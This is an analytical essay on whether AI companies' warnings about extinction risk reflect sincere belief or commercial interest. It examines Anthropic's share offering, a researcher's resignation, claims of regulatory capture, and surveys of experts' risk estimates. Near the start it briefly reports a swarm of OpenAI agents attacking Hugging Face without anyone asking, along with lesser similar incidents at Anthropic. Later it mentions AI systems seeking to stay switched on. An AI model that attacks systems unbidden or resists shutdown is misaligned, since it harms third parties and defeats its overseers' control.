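In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, writing that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the post had drawn more than 115 million views by 9 September. Coxon left with no shares because he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any.

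On 12 September Amodei published his first call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although in his account nobody had asked them to. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

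In the prospectus for its share offering, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

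The companies spoke out together again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes their statements. Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

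### How a warning can pay

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks fear of AI helps sales, because companies and governments that believe in the danger will have to buy AI to defend themselves. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) also quotes him on the publicity: "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

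A reputation for caution also helps a company hire. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. The State of AI notes that Coxon had joined for the same reason. But a company can lose this advantage if its actions don't match its words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

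Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that exist now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this point in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, noting that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The story also lists surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres and uncontrolled hacking among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. Hacking doesn't belong on that list, since Amodei gave an attack by AI agents as one of his two main reasons for slowing down in his September essay, and admitted there to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

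Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, and he argues that AI executives respond by pointing to a worse harm that hasn't happened yet. In 2021, European Commission documents on AI's risks did not mention societal collapse. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the companies' warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules in the same speech. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject.

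The order of events fits his theory but doesn't prove it. The EU's 2024 AI Act still restricted present-day uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and it added duties for the makers of the most powerful models. But Kayser-Bril's theory doesn't require a conspiracy. He thinks executives probably just noticed that the story worked, and they could have done so while believing it. His comparison also suggests why the strategy would be safer for AI companies than for cigarette makers. A smoker who believes the warning has a reason to quit, but a customer who believes that AI may one day end civilisation gains nothing by cancelling a subscription.

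### Rules that large companies can afford

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made it against Amodei's November plan. He said that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of a company's $20 billion revenue but 40% of a start-up's $50 million. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the related argument that fear of superintelligence is already concentrating AI in fewer hands and making it less open.

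Whether AI rules result in regulatory capture depends on whom they cover. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that are not building the most advanced models. Such an exemption would answer most of Sacks's complaint, although safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Voters can check a bill's text for the exemption when judging whether it is a case of capture.

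Accusing companies of regulatory capture can also serve an industry, and a LessWrong page on *Reverse regulatory capture* describes firms that do so to escape regulation altogether. Sacks invests in technology companies, so he too has a stake in this dispute. Large companies have not always wanted rules. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's hold over AI regulation as pervasive and varied in form. Companies that can weaken bills by ordinary lobbying have less need to build support for regulation by frightening people.

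AI companies can also profit from regulation in a subtler way. Suppose two of them each decide whether to race or slow down, and racing is expensive. The table gives invented profits for one company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Company races | $12 billion | $4 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by racing. The same is true for the rival, so both race and each earns $4 billion. If a law forced both to slow down, each would earn $10 billion. Companies usually can't agree privately to slow down, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

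A company that cared only about profit might ask for a law that slowed every AI company, and a company terrified of its own product would too. A listener can't infer the company's motive from the request alone.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

The writer Scott Alexander makes the fullest case against these suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026). He calls the theories of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

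His second reason is the most important here, because it concerns whether the belief or the stake came first. Alexander points to a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a debate about AI safety strategy in which Amodei and Yudkowsky both took part. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

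This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says. In 2013 he could not have been trying to raise the price of his shares, because they did not exist yet, and the idea of coordination was at least nine years old when he proposed it to Congress. His warnings look like a case of selection, in which his belief led him to acquire the stake.

What Amodei believed in 2013 is weaker evidence about why he proposed slowing down when he did. He writes that he rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He came to support slowing down in 2026, when, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His explanation is reasonable, but a company that has just taken the lead also has a motive to limit the pace of development. His 2013 beliefs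 don't show how much each reason contributed.

Alexander's argument also works less well for Altman. He too was alarmed before OpenAI began, saying in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention extinction. By the autumn of 2026 he was warning again. He may have been following the evidence each time, or OpenAI's interests. If he was following OpenAI's interests, he must have thought in 2023 and 2024 that reassurance served them better than alarm, which counts against the theory that alarm always benefits AI companies.

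Some critics can't see how anyone could believe the warnings and keep building. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to a different essay by Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that worried employees should quit and warn the public. Alexander opposes this and would rather have responsible companies get ahead, use their lead to make AI safer, and release their models only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. Buterin replies that in practice this plan is the same as that of people who simply want their own side to dominate, since both conclude that the good side should go faster.

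Buterin is right that the two plans look alike from outside, so continued building doesn't show that a company is insincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes at second hand Anthropic's stated view that a pause by one laboratory would only change who is in front. A sincere company might accept that argument, but a cynical one would also find it convenient. An outsider should therefore look at what the company gives up while it builds.

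### What investors made of the warnings

Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish depends on how investors, customers and governments react. Investors have mostly shown little concern about the warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Axios that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in his meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's value.

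Other investors thought warnings could hurt the companies. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of them, diluting everyone else's. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's stock could be less attractive because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow product releases. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported that the company expected to list public fear of AI among its main business risks.

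These opinions suggest that a warning brings a company a modest gain in attention and sales, along with a small chance of a very large loss if a government takes the warning seriously enough to seize shares or block a product. A founder might reasonably judge the net effect to be positive or negative.

Share prices would be a better guide than analysts' opinions. Economists can compare a company's return just after an announcement with the return that the rest of the market would predict, and treat the difference as investors' judgment of the announcement. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded when Amodei published his first essay, so this method can't measure the effect of his September warning. Anthropic's value had fallen from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion by 28 November, but that was before the joint pleas. On the day of the pleas, Anthropic also announced that unreleased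 Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards, which would make it hard to tell what had moved the price.

Executives at other technology companies have played down the dangers of AI, which is some indirect evidence that warning of them is not reliably good for business. The journalist Cade Metz has reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. However, these companies had other products to protect, and a company that sells little except AI may gain more from making AI sound important.

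### What Anthropic told its investors

A company can be liable to shareholders for what its prospectus says or leaves out. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss extinction with little consequence, as part of its brand, but that naming the risk to investors was a legal act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company listed extinction alongside the usual commercial risks.

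But liability gives lawyers a reason to list even unlikely risks, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. The length of a risk-factor section is therefore poor evidence that the company is alarmed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Yet Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known for warning of catastrophe, used 50,400.

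The filing's tone is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Unlike ExxonMobil, which publicly doubted what its own scientists predicted, Anthropic sounded more alarmed in its leader's essays than in its offer to shareholders.

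Anthropic's lawyers and managers seem to have softened the language in the prospectus because they thought investors would pay less if they took the danger seriously. If alarm helped to sell shares, they would have had reason to use it there. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could also take the softer language as a sign that the essays exaggerate. Both could be true, because a company might overstate a danger to the public while knowing that the same claim would put off shareholders.

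### Rules and delays that cost the speaker

A chief executive gives up very little by issuing a general warning, since essays about the risks of AI don't oblige Anthropic to do anything. Specific proposals are easier to judge, because a reader can work out whom they would hurt.

A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days between models would delay every company equally, so one that was six months ahead would stay six months ahead. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, however, each laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold of intelligence. The leader would reach the threshold first, and others could catch up while it waited. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, a power that officials would probably use first against the most advanced model. That part of his plan goes against the interest of a company in the lead, although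 nobody knows whether that company will stay ahead.

He has also asked for speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. Few companies ask the government to restrict an activity they have just told shareholders they can't do without. Still, Anthropic would lose much less under a limit that applied to all its rivals than under one it adopted alone, and Mowshowitz notes that it has not offered to limit its own pace unilaterally, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

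Actions a company takes alone are better evidence than proposals. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. By the end of November, Amodei could point to some restraint, as Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule, and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. OpenAI said in September that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Outsiders can't check the original schedules, and six weeks is short for a company that expects catastrophe. But a rival could have used that time, so these delays deserve more weight than any of the essays.

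The delays are informative even if the companies only wanted to avoid lawsuits or an embarrassing accident. A company that holds back a product because it fears an accident must think one is fairly likely, and its customers should probably think so too. But the delay doesn't show whether the company fears a costly failure or the end of humanity.

### Founders, staff and people who left

Founders own the most shares and are the freest to say what they like. Employees who stay also own shares, and they risk annoying their employer. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, a research lead at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believed AI "could cause human extinction" and that commercial pressure was one reason they carried on. His colleague Evan Hubinger had given a personal estimate of extinction risk above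 10%, but stressed that the risk from current models was low. Hubinger's statement is close to the most profitable thing an employee could say, because it suggests that current products are safe to buy and that future ones will be immensely powerful, though it may also be exactly what he thinks. Marks's remark about commercial pressure is harder to explain as salesmanship.

Coxon's case is stronger because of what he gave up. If he had waited two more months, he would have owned his shares at about the time Anthropic went public, and could have issued the same warning then. Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions of dollars by not waiting. A person who didn't believe the warning would make that sacrifice only if he valued the fame more than the money. The sacrifice rules out the selfish motive critics mention most, that he was trying to raise the value of his own Anthropic stock. It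 doesn't rule out every selfish motive, because fame on that scale can lead to a career.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could lose value if his campaign led to a ban on recursive self-improvement. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about the pressure to do so later. A campaigner who wanted to damage the company would probably have left that out.

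Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%. Researchers who resigned after years in the industry had usually received their shares already, so leaving did not cost them past earnings, but it still cost them future pay.

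Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. The people who make such sacrifices are also a biased sample of insiders. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and the few who are frightened enough to give up a fortune will be among the most pessimistic. Coxon's resignation is therefore stronger evidence of Coxon's own beliefs than of what the other employees believe.

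### The stakes of those who are not worried

The same questions apply to people who say there is little to fear. LeCun, whose start-up Alexander values at $3 billion, was already calling language models a dead end when he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. That opinion went against his employer's interest then, so it deserves some credit. His warning of an AI bubble, made while he was raising $1 billion, was also slightly against his interest. But his view that AI poses no threat to humanity has never gone against his or his employer's interest, because neither Meta nor his start-up would benefit from public alarm.

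The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all valuable work, are in a similar position. They have argued publicly against fears of an AI takeover. When accused of self-interest, one of them points to hundreds of comments he had written since 2023, before he planned to start a company. Anyone who accepts Alexander's evidence about Amodei in 2013 should accept this too. It is evidence that he is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound.

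Sacks and Huang would both lose money if governments slowed AI down, as would many investors who have never said anything about it. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the online campaign against people who warn about AI. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the opposite message. Paid campaigns on either side are almost no evidence about the danger, because their sponsors would have paid for them whether or not it was real.

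A sceptic's counterpart to Coxon would be someone who gave up money to say that AI is safe. A chip maker that asked for tighter limits on its own sales would also be making a costly statement, but in support of the warnings. People in the industry rarely have to sacrifice anything to say that AI is safe, so sceptics are harder to test than those who warn. That doesn't make sceptics wrong, because people who think a danger is imaginary have no reason to give anything up over it.

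### Charities that depend on concern

Safety charities have the opposite problem, because donors fund them to warn of danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reportedly pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000.

Money alone probably doesn't explain Yudkowsky's and Soares's views. Safety researchers at OpenAI start at $310,000 or more, plus shares, so people with the right skills could earn as much or more by working for the companies they criticise. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky is harder to compare, since his career rests on his reputation for thinking about this danger. He may have more to lose in status than in money. He has been warning about AI for more than twenty years, and if he changed his mind, he would have to admit that he had been wrong for most of his adult life.

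Yudkowsky says that a donor gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also points out that he has already changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he realised that advanced AI might not be safe by default, and said so to a major donor who had been paying him to build it as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he decided that the technical work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. Both changes were towards greater alarm, so although the first went against a donor's wishes, they don't show that today's donors would keep paying if he became less worried.

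If a safety group published evidence that AI was less dangerous than its donors believed, it would be speaking against its own interest and would deserve the same extra credit as a company that delayed a profitable model.

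## Whether AI experts with a stake give different answers

If stakes drive what experts believe about AI, those with different stakes should answer the same question differently. Researchers have asked company staff, academics and AI safety workers about the chance of catastrophe. In the larger surveys, company staff and academics gave similar answers. AI safety workers gave much higher figures, but we would expect that even if nobody's stake had affected their judgement.

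### What 2,778 researchers answered

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has run the longest series of these surveys. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

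The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because a minority of the researchers gave very high figures. The lower half of the answers can't have averaged more than 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

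The optimists and pessimists in this survey disagreed less than the public debate suggests. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The figures also depend on the wording. The team randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 10% for the version only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, twice the median for the version about AI causing it in any way. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Kahneman's subjects made the same mistake when they judged a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although in this survey different people answered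 each version.

Questions about timing produced even larger contradictions. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every job only by 2116. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it a very large survey full of contradictions. He is right that the answers are inconsistent, which makes them poor evidence for an exact figure. The inconsistency weakens the broader finding less. A typical AI researcher thought the danger neither negligible nor likely, since all three versions of the question gave a median of 5% or 10%.

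### Who replied, and who was asking

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not take part. A commenter on the paper suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey, which would make respondents look more worried than the field as a whole.

Grace replies to the objection that safety enthusiasts rushed to take part in AI Impacts' survey in its *FAQ*, from October 2025. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Grace looked separately at people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so safety enthusiasts can't be the reason for the headline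 figure.

This doesn't show what the people who ignored the email would have said, but we can estimate how much their answers could matter. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, took up the question in the same discussion. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If researchers who think this were three times as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share would be between 17% and 26%. So even with a strong bias of this kind, about one AI researcher in five would still give at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

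Some critics distrust the people who ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the wording and to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has no need to please funders, and that much of it pays respondents to reduce bias. Easy funding isn't very reassuring, because the funders may be giving readily out of shared concern about AI. A better defence is that AI Impacts' stake could affect the results only through the choice of people and questions, and the team has published how it chose both.

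A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The team had asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?"

Grace points out that only 4% of the people the London team contacted responded, compared with 15% for her survey, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She has a stake in that comparison, but the response rates are easy to check. The two results are also compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of filling the internet with lies could sensibly name the lies as the bigger worry. Grace's question is better for learning whether researchers take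 extinction seriously, and the London question is better for learning what they would like governments to work on first.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, with fewer respondents, and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That view goes against the interests of researchers at the leading companies, but it may not go against those of professors, since a slowdown at those companies could make it easier for universities to keep up and to hire.

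### The same question put to different groups

Grace's team compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and both groups had a median of at least 5%, though they could still have differed a good deal. The team found a clearer difference by where people had studied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher figures for extinction and expected human-level machines about 11 years earlier than everyone else. No one has suggested that a first degree in Asia is a conflict of interest, so groups of experts can evidently differ for reasons other than a stake.

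The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the eight-week argument between sceptics and concerned forecasters, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. It regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts, mostly about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect the economy and society. The first results showed no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and people who work on policy. But the experts as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies had predicted.

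The people with the largest stakes gave different forecasts from other experts, while ordinary industry staff didn't. Owning a large share of a company may have affected their forecasts, but chief executives also see their companies' newest models before anyone else, and people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to found an AI company.

In interviews with 25 researchers, published in March 2026, academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that AI would soon start improving itself explosively. Yet 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many academics must have agreed with company researchers that the danger was serious while doubting that it was close.

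The gaps are much wider between people who work on AI risk and everyone else. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The next table compares these answers with those of the 2023 researchers and the audience at a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026.

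| Group | Number | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | 89 | 40% to 60% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | 89 | 60% to 80% |

The Harvard audience was the most worried group, and probably almost none of its members had a financial stake in AI risk. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 people who studied or worked at universities and the 64 who didn't. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points, but the audience's interest in the topic clearly mattered much more than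 where its members worked.

Knowledge may explain some of the differences too. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with ideas like this one.

Safety advocates might conclude that sceptics would worry if they knew more. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried read more about AI safety, as they have more reason to do. The Harvard talk gives a little evidence on each side. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the arguments, nine became more worried and none less. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less so. An hour with one of the book's authors could have persuaded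 the newcomers whether or not the arguments were sound.

### Why a gap is weak evidence of bias

The safety leaders' mean of 34% is about twice the researchers' 16.2%. Selection could account for most of this gap without anyone's stake having distorted their answer, though a critic could attribute it to jobs and donations that depend on alarm. The more worried half of the ordinary researchers averaged at least 27%, so a conference that invited only people from that half would have had a mean most of the way to 34%, even if nobody changed their mind afterwards. Selection probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since people who spend their days with others who share a belief seldom become less sure of it.

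Kestin and Soares note that selection could also make AI researchers' estimates of the risk too low, since people who think the technology will kill everyone are less likely to choose a career building it. Soares has a stake in this argument, because it makes the experts' 5% seem a weaker reason to doubt his own much higher figure, but the argument is still fair. The 2,778 researchers have a stake too. Nearly all of them would lose status, and many would lose income, if the public turned against AI research.

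A gap could also arise because one side knows things the other doesn't. Company researchers work with models that the public hasn't seen, and 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies and governments to keep more of the most capable systems for internal use. If that happens, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether company staff disagree with academics because of commercial interests or because of what they have seen in unreleased models. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought it very problematic that everyone assumes company scientists must know what they are talking about. Another thought the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against work from traditional universities.

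Some of academics' reasons for caution have little to do with the evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by a computer scientist, traces these reasons to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. Academics learned to stress rigorous results and avoid predictions. Professors risk looking foolish if they speculate about the end of the world and risk very little by saying nothing, so they have a status stake in reassurance, or at least in silence. The paper's author thinks academics are still a bit more cautious than others, but that AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed.

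### Why agreement doesn't show that stakes are harmless

Even if company staff and academics gave the same median, working for a company could still affect judgement, because two effects could cancel out. Suppose that what company researchers see at work would raise an impartial person's estimate from 5% to 10%, but their salaries lead them to halve it. They will then answer 5%, the same as academics who have seen none of this evidence.

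The comparison also fails if the academics aren't independent of the companies. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla published *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Nearly six in ten of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

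A newer study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch et al., 2025), counts papers instead of people. Among almost 50,000 papers from ten top AI conferences, the share funded by industry rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. The two counts differ so much partly because a professor who has taken one company grant in their career counts as funded, while a paper counts only if its authors name a company as a sponsor.

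Industry funding seems to go to influential work. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies are good at choosing whom to fund. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less, which makes agreement among their authors less informative.

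This makes academics a poor stand-in for people without a stake, but it doesn't show that a grant has changed anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. A company that funds a professor's research on face recognition may neither know nor care what the professor thinks about extinction.

Asking people to declare their funding doesn't completely solve the problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) examined a field in which some of the same companies are active. It found that half of the articles in top journals had ties to industry that could have been disclosed, and that most of those ties were not. If AI researchers are similar, surveys will list some people with a stake as having none. Suppose that experts with company ties say 5% on average and those without say 15%, but a third of the people listed as having no ties do have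 them. The group listed as having no ties will average about 12%, and the measured gap will be a third smaller than the true one.

### How to separate selection from distortion

Nearly all of these surveys compare different people at one time. To tell whether a stake changes beliefs, researchers need to ask the same people before and after they acquire one. The next table gives invented average risk estimates for three groups of young researchers.

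| Group | Before anyone applies for a job | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined an AI company | 6% | 9% |
| Applied and narrowly missed | 6% | 7% |
| Never applied | 12% | 13% |

The full table shows that company staff were less worried than the people who never applied even before they were hired, and that working at the company made them more worried. Someone who saw only the later answers would still find staff less worried, and might blame their salaries. The people who narrowly missed a job are the best comparison, because they wanted the same work and were nearly as well qualified. Their estimates rose by one point, probably because of news that everyone saw, so the job itself added about two points to the staff's estimates.

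Those two points could still come from either the stake or what the new employees learned. To separate these, researchers would have to compare people who know the same things but have different amounts to lose. When a company's value jumps, an engineer who joined just before may own shares worth several times those of a colleague who joined just after, although the two do the same work and see the same models. If the richer colleagues were consistently calmer or more alarmed about AI, inside knowledge could hardly explain the difference.

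A simpler test would detect people whose stake changes their answers but not their beliefs. Grace's team already gives different versions of its questions to random groups. It could ask half the respondents about their employer and shares just before the extinction question, and the other half just after it. A gap between the halves would show that thinking about a stake changes what people say. Finding no gap would prove less, since people are usually aware of who pays them without being reminded.

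The existing surveys are too small for the before-and-after study, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. If 5% of its roughly 300 experts moved between universities and companies each year, there would be about 15 people to study. If individual changes of mind varied by around 10 points, the average change would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, which is as large as the typical researcher's estimate.

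A study of doctoral students would do better. Suppose researchers surveyed 2,000 students in their final year and again two years later, when perhaps a third had joined companies. With the same variation between individuals, they could measure the difference between the groups to within about one point. At the $50 per person that AI Impacts has paid its respondents, the two rounds would cost $200,000. Comparing early and late employees would be harder, because only the companies know who received how many shares and when, and they would have to let outsiders question their staff in confidence.

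## Whose forecasts about AI have come true

Tracking doctoral students as they take jobs would show how much a stake changes beliefs, but it would take years. Anyone can already compare experts' old forecasts with what happened. A good record can outweigh a stake, because a listener who knows how often an expert with a stake has been right doesn't have to guess how often that expert raises false alarms.

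Past forecasts about AI weaken the case for distrusting company leaders. Forecasters with little to gain have mostly expected too little progress, while the leaders have been roughly right about what would happen, though they expected it somewhat too soon. But these forecasts were about test scores, revenue and dates, not catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions. Some questions concerned the next two or three years, and others the chance of extinction by 2100. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of them, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The scores appeared in September 2025 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential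 risk forecasting tournament?*

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields did almost equally well. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. Yet the typical tournament participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

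The four main AI questions went differently. Both groups expected too little, the superforecasters especially.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
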